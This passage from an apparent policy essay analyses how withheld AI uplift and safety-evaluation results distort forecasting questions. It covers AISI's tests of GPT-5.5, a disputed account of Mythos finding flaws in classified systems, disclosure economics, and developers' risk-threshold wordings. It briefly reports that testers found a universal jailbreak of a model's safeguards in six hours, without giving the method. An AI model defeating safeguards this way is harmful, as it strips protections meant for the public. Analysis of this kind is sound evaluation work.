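The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more open, at least about cyber. In April 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and named the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Those figures are specific enough to resolve a forecasting question without giving an attacker a usable technique.

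AISI also reported that its experts had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Its result therefore applies only to the configuration it tested, and would not resolve a question about whether the released product's safeguards could withstand six hours of expert attack.

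The institute's work on biology and chemistry has been harder to use in this way. In May 2024 it published early results for five models, which it identified only by colour names. It said that several of them answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions on biology and chemistry about as well as people with PhD-level training. Readers could learn that some leading models had expert knowledge, but not which ones. The institute used the colour names for its cyber results too, so the secrecy was not specific to biology at that stage. The biology and chemistry test also measured what the models know, while uplift depends on what people manage to do with them.

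Governments have a reasonable case for being more open about cyber tests than biology tests. A step count from a simulated network reveals almost nothing about how to attack a real one, and defenders can often fix a flaw once they know about it. In biology, the name of a task may point to a dangerous method, which is Bostrom's attention hazard, and defenders can't patch the human body as they can software. This is a reason to keep the task secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the model's identity secret, unless the model is already available and attackers could learn from the result which one to choose.

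AISI's findings can also appear in developers' documents. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The difference may reflect how much each body found, how much each allowed the companies to publish, or both. Developers also have a say in what their cards include, so a card is a less independent source than a report from AISI.

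British testing may become a less useful source of information on American models. AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI later that month to hold back Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it may still get access when American authorities test first. Later access leaves less time before a deadline, though, and a forecaster who counts on a British result should allow for the possibility that AISI never receives the model.

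### Two accounts of one Mythos test

Sometimes a secret test becomes public through a remark. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Later that month an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on a test in which Mythos identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

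An attacker who finds a vulnerability must still exploit it to break in, perhaps getting past other defences. Warner's remark covers both stages and the official's covers only the first, so a resolver's answer would depend on which remark they accepted.

| Question about the test | If Warner's remark is accurate | If only the official's account is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Did Mythos find vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours? | YES, by implication | YES |
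| Did Mythos break into a classified system within hours? | YES | Not established |
| Did Mythos break into most of the systems in the test? | Probably YES | Not established |
| Did Mythos give testers uplift over their usual tools? | Not established | Not established |

The official did not deny that Mythos broke in, since "this does not mean it could" is weaker than "it could not". The model might have exploited the flaws later, or the testers might never have let it try. The official's account therefore does not justify resolving the second question as NO. The third question is also unclear because "almost all of our classified systems" could refer to every such system in the government or only to those in the test, and neither man said how many there were.

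Suppose a forecaster had given the second question a 10% chance of resolving Yes. For the same forecast and the same events in the test, her Brier score would be 0.81 if the resolver relied on Warner and 0.01 if he wrongly took the official's words as a denial. If he judged that the reports conflicted and resolved the question as Ambiguous, she would get no score.

Neither account is clearly more trustworthy. Warner spoke on the record and named his source, but he was relaying someone else's briefing in a single sentence, which could easily blur the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The official drew that distinction explicitly, which makes the narrower account somewhat more convincing as a description of the test. But the official was anonymous, and officials have an obvious reason to play down a break-in to classified systems. If the results are classified, Rudd can't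 settle the matter publicly unless they are declassified.

A question about public statements would have been easier to settle. "Will a member of Congress say publicly by 30 June 2026 that an AI model broke into a classified American system?" would resolve as YES based on Warner's statement, whether or not he was right. Whoever writes the question has to choose between asking about public statements and asking about the test itself, and to say in advance whether a second-hand remark or an anonymous official counts.

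Neither account shows how much uplift Mythos gave, because neither compares it with anything else. Skilled human testers with the same access might have found the same flaws in the same few hours, or taken months. That June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government about its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were not describing the government's test, but if they were right about it too, an older or open-source model might have done nearly as well. The uplift from Mythos over the tools the testers already had would then be small, even if Warner's remark were entirely true.

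## How withheld results distort a question's resolution

Whether developers and governments withhold an uplift result probably depends on the result itself, since they have the most reason to hide a large uplift ratio. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Random withholding would leave forecasters with fewer answers, but the published results would still be a fair sample of the whole. When withholding depends on the result, even a careful resolver who works only from public results will get a skewed picture.

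### A hundred studies

Take the running question, which asks whether a study will find that novices succeed at least twice as often with a frontier model. Assume for now that somebody is certain to finish exactly one qualifying study in time. Let U mean that the study found uplift of that size, and D that its holder disclosed the result by the deadline. Suppose that P(U) is 0.40, P(D given U) is 0.50 and P(D given not U) is 0.90. These numbers are invented, but they describe a plausible world in which holders publish nearly all reassuring results and half of the alarming ones. A hundred such studies would on average divide like this:

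| | Disclosed | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found uplift | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Did not find uplift | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

A default-NO rule settles a question as NO if no qualifying evidence is public by the deadline, so only the 20 disclosed findings of uplift produce a YES. The chance of a YES is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, half the chance that the study found uplift. The other 80 questions resolve as NO, and 20 of those NOs are wrong because the study found uplift but the finding was withheld.

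Under annulment, the resolver cancels the 26 questions without a public result and settles the other 74. Of those, 20 resolve as YES, a share of 0.27. This is closer to 0.40 but still too low, because annulment removes half of the studies that found uplift and only a tenth of those that didn't.

Of the 26 withheld results, 20 show uplift. If a study has finished and its holder has not released the result, the probability that it found uplift is therefore 20/26, or about 0.77.

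A forecaster who believes all these numbers should not announce 0.40 under the default-NO rule. The Brier score compares her forecast with the recorded resolution, which is YES with probability 0.20, so if she announces p her expected score is

0.20(1 − p)² + 0.80p² = (p − 0.20)² + 0.16.

Her expected score is lowest at p = 0.20. Announcing 0.20 gives her an expected score of 0.16, while announcing 0.40 gives 0.20. Her forecast of 0.20 is honest, since it is what she believes about the event that the resolver will record. Under annulment her best forecast is 0.27, because the cancelled questions don't affect her score.

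### When the bias vanishes or reverses

More generally, let u be P(U), a the chance that a holder discloses a finding of uplift, and b the chance that a holder discloses a finding of no uplift. The default-NO rule gives a YES with probability u × a, which is below u unless holders disclose every finding of uplift. Making a and b equal doesn't help. If u is 0.4 and holders publish half of all findings, the rule still produces only 20 YES resolutions in a hundred, instead of 40.

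If questions with withheld results are annulled instead, the odds of a YES among settled questions are the true odds multiplied by a/b, so the bias depends only on the ratio of the two rates. In the example, multiplying the true odds of 40 to 60 by 0.50/0.90 gives 20 to 54. If a equals b, there is no bias, however many results stay secret. A developer can make both rates 100% by committing to disclosure before it knows the result.

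The bias under annulment reverses if holders are more likely to disclose a finding of uplift than a finding of none. Researchers may not bother to write up a trial in which nothing happened, and a group that raises money for biosecurity may prefer to publicise the alarming one. Governments can also have reasons to advertise bad results, as the US Commerce Department did with its tests of DeepSeek's models. With the true probability fixed at 0.40, the three disclosure patterns compare as follows:

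| Chance of disclosure (uplift / no uplift) | YES under default-NO | YES share under annulment | Probability of uplift given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 90% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% / 50% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The YES share under annulment is never lower than under default-NO, because both rules count the same YES resolutions and annulment divides them by a smaller total. When holders hide alarming results more often than reassuring ones, the annulment share therefore falls between the default-NO share and the true one, so annulment is less biased. When they hide reassuring results more often, annulment overstates the true share, and default-NO can be closer to it. In weapons-relevant laboratory work, alarming results are much more likely than reassuring ones to stay hidden, which favours annulment.

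But annulment removes about a quarter of the forecasters' questions in the example, and forecasters who expect a question to be annulled have less reason to work on it carefully. A default-NO rule at least resolves the question on time, and it introduces no bias if the question is explicitly about whether somebody will publicly report uplift.

A resolver could also count silence as YES. In the example, this would give 20 + 26 = 46 YES resolutions, which is closer to the true 40 than the count under either of the other rules. Economists have a well-known argument for treating silence as an admission, although doing so sounds unfair to developers.

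### The argument that silence gives the answer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would gain by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. He can't profit from being vague, so he discloses the exact number.

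Economists call this unravelling, and it applies to uplift ratios too. Suppose five developers have finished trials with ratios of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each wants to look safe. If readers assumed that a silent developer had the average ratio of 3, the developers with 1 and 2 would do better by publishing. The average among the remaining three is 4, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. That raises the average to 4.5, so the developer with 4 publishes. Only the developer with 5 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can work out its ratio from its silence.

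Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. If the buyer always acts on what the salesman's reports and omissions imply, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase. If uplift results worked this way, resolvers would rarely need a rule for silence, and the right rule would be to treat it as YES.

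He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A resolver with fifteen minutes to read a very long system card is in much the same position. If the resolver knew that a developer had run ten trials and featured the three most reassuring, he could assume that the other seven were no more reassuring than the least reassuring of those three, but he could not infer this without knowing about all ten.

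The argument also needs claims that outsiders can check. Grossman's main case covers statements that a buyer can verify afterwards at almost no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. An uplift ratio published without its rubric has some of the same weakness, since outsiders can't test it. If readers don't believe reassuring numbers, a developer with a good result gains little by publishing it, so readers can infer less from its silence.

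### When nobody knows whether a study exists

Grossman specifies that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can in effect verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". That assumption is often false for uplift studies, because developers can keep whole trials and government reviews private.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that could move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In his model, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none. Senders with bad news can then hide among those who have no evidence, so unravelling stops partway.

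A small example shows how much they can hide. Put results on a scale from 0 (most alarming) to 1 (most reassuring), with every value equally likely, and suppose readers think there is a chance q that a developer ran no study. Call the estimate that readers form from silence t. A developer with a result below t stays quiet, and one with a result above t publishes. The silent developers are then a mixture of those without a study, whose results would have averaged 0.5, and those hiding a result, which average t/2. For readers to be right on average, t has to satisfy

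t = [q × 0.5 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

This is a special case of a condition in *Random Disclosure Costs* by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026). If q is 0.5, t is about 0.41, so developers can hide the worst 41% of results. If q is 0.1, meaning there is little doubt that a study took place, they can still hide the worst 24%.

The same doubt drastically changes the answer to the running question. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anybody completes a qualifying study. Of 200 cases, 100 have no study and 26 have a withheld result, so 126 end in silence. Twenty of those 126 conceal a finding of uplift, so the probability that such a finding exists, given silence, is 0.16 instead of 0.77. The probability was 0.20 before anyone observed the silence, so silence is now weak evidence against a finding of uplift, even though holders still hide alarming results five times as often as reassuring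 ones. With these disclosure rates, silence raises the probability only if the chance of a study is above about 68%.

A rule that counted silence as YES would now resolve 146 of the 200 questions as YES, when only 40 should be. Annulment also works poorly, because the resolver can't tell a withheld study from one that doesn't exist and has to cancel 63% of the questions.

Outside reviews don't necessarily remove the doubt. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes a range of options for public disclosure, starting with disclosing nothing about the review. Forecasters couldn't distinguish a review on those terms from no review. Announcing that a study has finished, even without its results, would reveal much more than it seems to, because it would move forecasters from the 0.16 case to the 0.77 case. A developer with a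 hazardous result might therefore refuse to announce even that.

### Silence for honest reasons

The seller in Grossman's model would lose only the chance to mislead by telling the truth. A developer that publishes a dangerous result, however, might help someone commit an attack, and readers can't see how large the developer thinks that risk is.

Bertomeu and colleagues' model fits this situation well, although they wrote it for managers and investors. Each sender has a private cost of disclosure and publishes only if the benefit exceeds that cost. If the cost is always zero, the result is full unravelling. If the cost is sometimes zero and sometimes infinite, the model reduces to Dye's, because a sender who can't disclose behaves like one with nothing to disclose. For an uplift study, the cost would include the harm an attacker might do with the information.

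Bertomeu and colleagues show that unravelling can still lead to full disclosure if the disclosure cost never exceeds the value of what the sender reveals, though they consider some withholding more plausible when both outcomes are possible. But most people wouldn't consider the risk of a biological attack a small cost, and a developer that sincerely fears one will withhold the result however suspicious its readers become.

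Whether such a silence is also bad news depends on where the hazard lies. If it lies in the finding itself, holders will withhold alarming results more often than reassuring ones. Suppose that developers care only about safety and, because of the hazard, withhold half of the findings of uplift and a tenth of the others. These are the original rates, so a reader who knows that a study took place should still put the probability of uplift at 0.77, even if he trusts the developer completely.

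If a trial is withheld because its method is hazardous, the lack of publication may reveal nothing about its result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. A trial that used such techniques might stay secret even if the participants learned nothing useful. If trials that find uplift and trials that don't are disclosed at the same rate, the lack of publication leaves the probability at 0.40.

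Some holders do volunteer bad news. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found a substantial number of negative surprises, which earlier models without random costs would rule out. Anthropic similarly published a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Silence is less worrying from a developer that regularly reports awkward results than from one that reports only good ones. But even a good record may not predict whether a developer would publish a much larger ratio, which would also be more hazardous to release.

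Developers may also publish results too late to resolve a question. In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender whose evidence is dated releases bad evidence only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the current situation. A developer might likewise wait until it has retired a model to publish an alarming ratio, though the analogy is imperfect because newer models usually help people more than older ones do. If a question's deadline is in 2027, a result published in 2029 is as useless to the resolver as one that is never published.

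### Calibration records

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 40% chance, about 40% of them happen. Under the default-NO rule, a forecaster who correctly gave each of the hundred studies a 40% chance of finding uplift would see only 20 of her questions resolve as YES, so she would wrongly appear to overestimate how often studies find uplift.

Her rival forecasts 20% every time because he thinks that uplift is rare and that developers publish everything. Both beliefs are wrong, but the errors cancel, so he looks perfectly calibrated. His average Brier score is 0.16 on the official resolutions, and hers is 0.20. Against the ground truth, he would have scored 0.28 and she would have scored 0.24. A platform that picks its experts by official score would therefore prefer the forecaster who understands the subject less.

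More data of the same kind would not fix this. It would take about forty resolutions of independent questions to reliably distinguish a 20% YES rate from a 40% one, and there are far fewer than forty studies like the one in the running question. Even thousands of resolutions would leave the cause of the YES rate unclear. The rate would be 20% if studies found uplift 20% of the time and holders disclosed every such finding, if studies found it 40% of the time and holders disclosed half, or if studies found it 80% of the time and holders disclosed a quarter.

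If a platform knew that all hundred studies had taken place and kept separate counts of YES, NO and silence, it could calculate that between 20% and 46% of them found uplift. The lower figure assumes that every withheld result was reassuring, and the upper figure assumes that every one was alarming. Reporting this wide range would be more honest than reporting a single figure of 20% or 27%.

### Readers who take the forecast as a probability of uplift

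A policy adviser who looks up the running question is unlikely to study its fallback rule. If the forecast is 20%, she will probably report a one-in-five chance that AI doubles a novice's success rate, although the forecasters put the chance of such a finding at 40%. If her department tightens its rules at 30%, it will leave them unchanged. After the deadline, she may see that the question resolved as NO and conclude that researchers looked for the effect and didn't find it. In the original example, a quarter of the questions that resolve as NO do so even though a withheld study found the effect.

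A reader could divide the forecast by the disclosure rate to estimate the chance of uplift, but outsiders can't observe that rate. A forecast of 20% implies a 25% chance of uplift if those who hold such findings disclose 80% of them, and a 40% chance if they disclose half.

Experience may not teach readers to be more suspicious either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) describe laboratory games in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. Policy readers get almost no feedback on withheld uplift results, since the truth may stay hidden for decades.

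Changes in the forecast are even easier to misread than its level. Suppose the chance of a finding of uplift stayed at 40%, but a halt to publication like the one at CAISI cut the chance of disclosure from 50% to 25%. Forecasters who understood the rule would lower their forecast from 20% to 10%, and an adviser could mistake this for good news about AI. If the chance of a finding instead doubled to 80%, and the greater danger led holders to disclose only a quarter of such findings rather than half, the forecast would stay at 20%.

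## Published summary verdicts

A developer that considers its evidence too hazardous to publish can still issue a summary verdict, a short public conclusion such as "threshold reached", without the evidence behind it. If every holder of such evidence did this for every study, whatever the study found, alarming results would be as likely to reach the resolver as reassuring ones. The resolver would have a verdict to read before the deadline, and an attacker would learn very little.

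But how a question resolves then depends on a few words, which developers don't choose with forecasters in mind. Some current wordings mean that the developer found uplift, while others mean only that it is being careful.

### From test results to a label

A developer starts with a threshold described in words. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Staff then run automated tests, have experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes run a trial with human participants. None of this measures the threshold directly, since nobody can ethically test whether novices cause severe harm. Someone has to judge whether the indirect evidence shows that the model meets the threshold, and how sure the company must be before it applies the label.

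Readers who see only the label can't tell how large the effect was, what the comparison group was, or whether the tests agreed. Ratios of 2.1 and 9 may look the same to them. For forecasters, the most damaging omission is the burden of proof, because developers with the same beliefs can publish opposite verdicts. Suppose two developers each believe there is a 40% chance that their model meaningfully helps novices. One applies the label whenever the chance exceeds 10%, so it announces that it is treating the model as High. The other applies it only above 90%, so it announces that the model has not crossed the threshold.

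### The wordings in use

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code to complete tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records a decision to "treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain" as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had switched on safeguards, such as refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, without definitive evidence that they were needed.

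The designation was therefore a decision about safeguards. It is easy to mistake for a finding about the model, as Semafor did in its headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, read it more accurately in *Risky Business*, which praises OpenAI for choosing the High rating "even without definitive evidence of risk".

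| Wording | What the developer asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Treated as High as a precaution" | It has applied the safeguards for that level | Whether the model gives the help that defines the level |
| "Cannot rule out" | Its evidence does not exclude such help | How likely such help is |
| "Threshold reached" | It judges that the model gives such help | How far above the threshold the model is |
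| "Not crossed" | It judges that the model falls short | How far short, and how sure the developer is |

"Cannot rule out" is the weakest of these verdicts, because a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say it. If a question resolves YES on those words, poor testing makes a YES more likely.

OpenAI's verdicts also shifted in the first seven months of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) recounts that OpenAI first reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It then reported that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the High threshold. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same family as o3, as High. The new model could do more, but some of the change may have come from OpenAI requiring less proof. Outsiders who see only the labels can't tell how much each factor contributed.

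Anthropic's wording also shifted in 2026. Under its lower threshold, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have them. The change may reflect better evidence or just a different drafter. Either way, a strict resolver could answer NO in June and YES in September to the question of whether Anthropic had reported that a model *has* CB-1 capabilities.

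Also in June, Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5's uplift "limited" for attackers who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, and was uncertain how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise. This summary is more informative than a bare label, but a resolver would have to work out what it means for a question about CB-1.

### One statement and two answers

Consider two questions that somebody could reasonably have written in the spring of 2026:

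- *Will Anthropic report by 30 June 2026 that one of its models can significantly help attackers seeking biological or chemical weapons?*
- *Will Anthropic report by 30 June 2026 that one of its models has crossed its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons?*

A single passage from Anthropic about Mythos 5 resolves the two questions in opposite ways, though a busy reader might take both to ask whether Anthropic thinks AI gives real help with such weapons. Anthropic's verdict that the model had not crossed CB-2 resolves the threshold question NO, while its view that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" resolves the question about help YES. A forecaster who had given both questions a 30% chance would have a Brier score of 0.09 on the threshold question and 0.49 on the question about help.

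Anthropic's statements are consistent. A model could give a well-funded team of experts a great deal of uplift by letting them work much faster, without replacing the scarce expertise that CB-2 is about.

The statement also includes the phrase "without safeguards", so a question about models that anyone can use would not resolve as YES on it. Fable 5, the version on general release, keeps its safeguards.

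The CB-1 verdict comes closest to the running question because it concerns people with basic training, but "meaningfully help" could describe a ratio well below two.

### Metaculus question 30753

In December 2024, the organisers of a forecasting survey asked the public, in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), whether OpenAI would report a system by the end of 2025 "as having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A pre-mitigation score was OpenAI's rating of a model before it added safeguards, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI published these scores, so a resolver could look one up without needing secret data.

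Then OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, with more than eight months left on the question. The new framework tracked biological and chemical capability but had no CBRN category. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as Ambiguous. Two sister questions, on cybersecurity and model autonomy, could still be resolved because OpenAI had already reported scores of Medium for both under the old framework. Metaculus resolved both as YES.

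OpenAI's July announcement made the CBRN question harder. By then, a careful resolver could have defended any of three answers.

| Resolution | Reason |
|---|---|
| YES | OpenAI applied its High label for biology and chemistry, and the new threshold closely resembles part of the old one |
| NO | OpenAI never reported a pre-mitigation CBRN score of High, only a decision to treat a launch as High |
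| Ambiguous | The scale that the question named no longer existed |

Under the old definition, a model was rated High if it could either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat. The new threshold of meaningful help to a novice is very close to the second criterion, so YES is a sensible reading of the question's intent.

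The survey's organisers eventually resolved the question as YES. Eli Lifland, one of the three people who had announced in May that it would be Ambiguous, was in charge of the survey's resolutions, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. He kept his own forecasts off the named leaderboard for that reason. On Metaculus, however, the question was still unresolved in July 2026, more than six months after its scheduled resolution date, with a forecast of 10%.

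The median forecast in the survey was 30%. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolves as YES and 0.09 if it resolves as NO, and it is not scored if the question resolves as Ambiguous. All three resolutions rest on the same public statements, so the forecaster's record depended on how somebody read a label.

Epoch AI wrote that forecasters in the survey had not expected models to give meaningful help to non-experts, and that this "turned out wrong" because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". This conclusion puts too much weight on how the question resolved. OpenAI had applied the High label to at least two earlier models while stating that it lacked definitive evidence of such help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same summer, found no significant advantage for novices with AI.

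The forecasters more clearly underestimated OpenAI's willingness to use the label. Epoch AI suggests that they overrated the company's incentive to play down its risk levels, but considers this a small part of the explanation. It may have been a larger part, since OpenAI voluntarily used a label that brought it alarming headlines.

### What developers can publish safely

Two documents try to establish which details can accompany a verdict. One is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models. It sorts information into three tiers by audience: the public, trusted networks such as government agencies and vetted researchers, and the few parties responsible for dealing with the risk. As a precaution, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this would create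 no information or attention hazard.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what a reader needs to judge a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, most of them from outside the AI companies, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. STREAM grades the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test.

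| Item | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and field of biology | Public | State the capability and threat the test concerns |
| Type of test | Public, in outline | State the number and type of items and how they are scored |
| Model tested | Public, depending on results | State the exact version and which safeguards were active |
| Example task | Public if harmless | Give one item and a response |
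| People tested or used for comparison | Public profile and performance | Describe recruitment, performance and differences from the AI test |
| Main results | Public, in outline, depending on results | Give typical scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Method of analysis | Public, depending on results | Explain how graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Results that would change the verdict | Not listed | State them, and whether the developer fixed them in advance |
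| Limitations and disputes | Public limitations | Describe notable disagreements over interpretation |
| Full threat model, detailed methods and analysis | Trusted networks, or fewer people | Omit sensitive details |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Trusted networks, though experts disagree | Describe in sufficient detail |
| Specific weaknesses in a model | Private until fixed, or for a set period such as 12 months | Omit sensitive details |
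| Training data and private test sets | Private | Not on the checklist |

When a developer leaves out something on the STREAM list, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that it show the material to an independent body and print that body's statement in its report.

The Forum puts human performance in its public tier by default because it believes this information probably would not add to the risk. A developer could therefore publish the two success rates needed to resolve the running question while keeping the workflow and the detailed method private.

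How much is published depends largely on the results. If a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since there is less to give away and outsiders have more reason to check. Each rule makes sense for safety, but together they produce detailed reports of reassuring results and short reports of alarming ones, and this selective reporting biases how forecasting questions resolve.

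Withholding should affect a question about the overall risk level much less than a question about a ratio. The Forum expects developers to publish risk levels whether they are high or low, except when a finding would itself confirm a specific new threat. A question writer who chooses the risk level gives up precision and faces all the problems of wording, but is far more likely to get an answer.

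### How much a verdict gives away

A summary verdict contains little information, as measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict on a scale with k levels carries at most log₂(k) bits on average. That is 1 bit for "crossed" or "not crossed", about 1.6 for the three levels that Anthropic's two thresholds create, and 2 for OpenAI's old four-level scale. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a page of laboratory methods might contain a few thousand bits.

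A verdict that readers half expect carries less than the maximum. If they give YES a 20% chance, the average is

0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits.

The limit applies only to the average. In this case an unexpected YES carries 2.3 bits and an expected NO carries about 0.3.

However, the amount of information disclosed can grow with each verdict. A developer that publishes a yes-or-no verdict on 20 tasks for each of 10 models could disclose up to 200 bits. The total will usually be much lower because the verdicts are related. For example, if a model that can do one task can also do every easier task, each model has only 21 possible sets of verdicts, which convey at most about 4.4 bits per model, or 44 bits in total.

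Narrow questions are more worrying than that total suggests. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one item out of 1,024 if each answer halves the remaining items. A forecasting platform that asked separately about many agents and techniques could therefore produce a guide to the promising ones, even if each answer looked harmless. Asking one question about weapons-relevant work in general avoids this.

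Attention hazard also doesn't depend on the number of bits. "This model reached CB-1" and "this model makes that named pathogen easier to produce" could each carry one bit, but an attacker could learn where to look only from the second. Bits measure how much a reader's uncertainty falls, not what the reader might do next. A low bit count is a good reason to think that a verdict contains no recipe, but it can't show that the verdict is safe.

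### The bird flu papers

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed something very like a summary verdict for two papers on bird flu. Each described modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted its paper to *Nature*. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work.

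The conclusion, that a virus of this kind could spread through the air between mammals, contained very little information, but it was also the frightening part. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, and the board's attempt to withhold the rest made the work much better known.

The headline result alone also misled people. Many assumed that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died of it, but his revised paper made clear that they had not.

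Withholding the methods also caused a practical problem. Scientists who monitor flu needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but there was no workable system for sharing them only with those scientists. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, backing full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June.

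The practical objection is much weaker for uplift studies. Flu monitors needed the methods for their work, whereas a resolver needs only the answer, and a policy adviser can do a good deal with the answer and a rough effect size. The problem with attention still applies, as does the risk that readers will imagine the details. The vote also shows that full access does not guarantee agreement, since all 18 members could read the complete manuscript and a third still opposed publishing it.

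The board's advice changed within three months. A question on whether it would support full publication of both papers would have resolved as NO with a deadline at the end of January 2012 but as YES with a deadline at the end of April, though nobody had repeated the experiments in between.

### How much more to publish

McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside researchers need the evidence behind a verdict to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Detailed results also help outsiders forecast dangerous capabilities and prepare for them, and let evaluators learn from one another's mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that presented safety evidence selectively, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The comparison shows why the public shouldn't rely entirely on a verdict from a company that profits from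 a reassuring one, though it doesn't show that AI developers are presenting evidence selectively.

A developer can later publish a detail it withheld, but it can't take back one that an attacker has already read. This is a good argument for keeping tasks, transcripts and techniques private when there is real doubt about whether they are safe to publish, and for reviewing the decision later.

The information-hazard reason for withholding findings does not apply to harmless details that forecasters are missing, such as how sure OpenAI must be before it treats a model as High, which results would have led Anthropic to declare CB-2 crossed, or whether the staff who made the judgement disagreed. Developers could add these details to a verdict in a few sentences, and forecasters could then tell a precaution from a finding without seeing the test tasks.

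## Attestation by evaluators with restricted access

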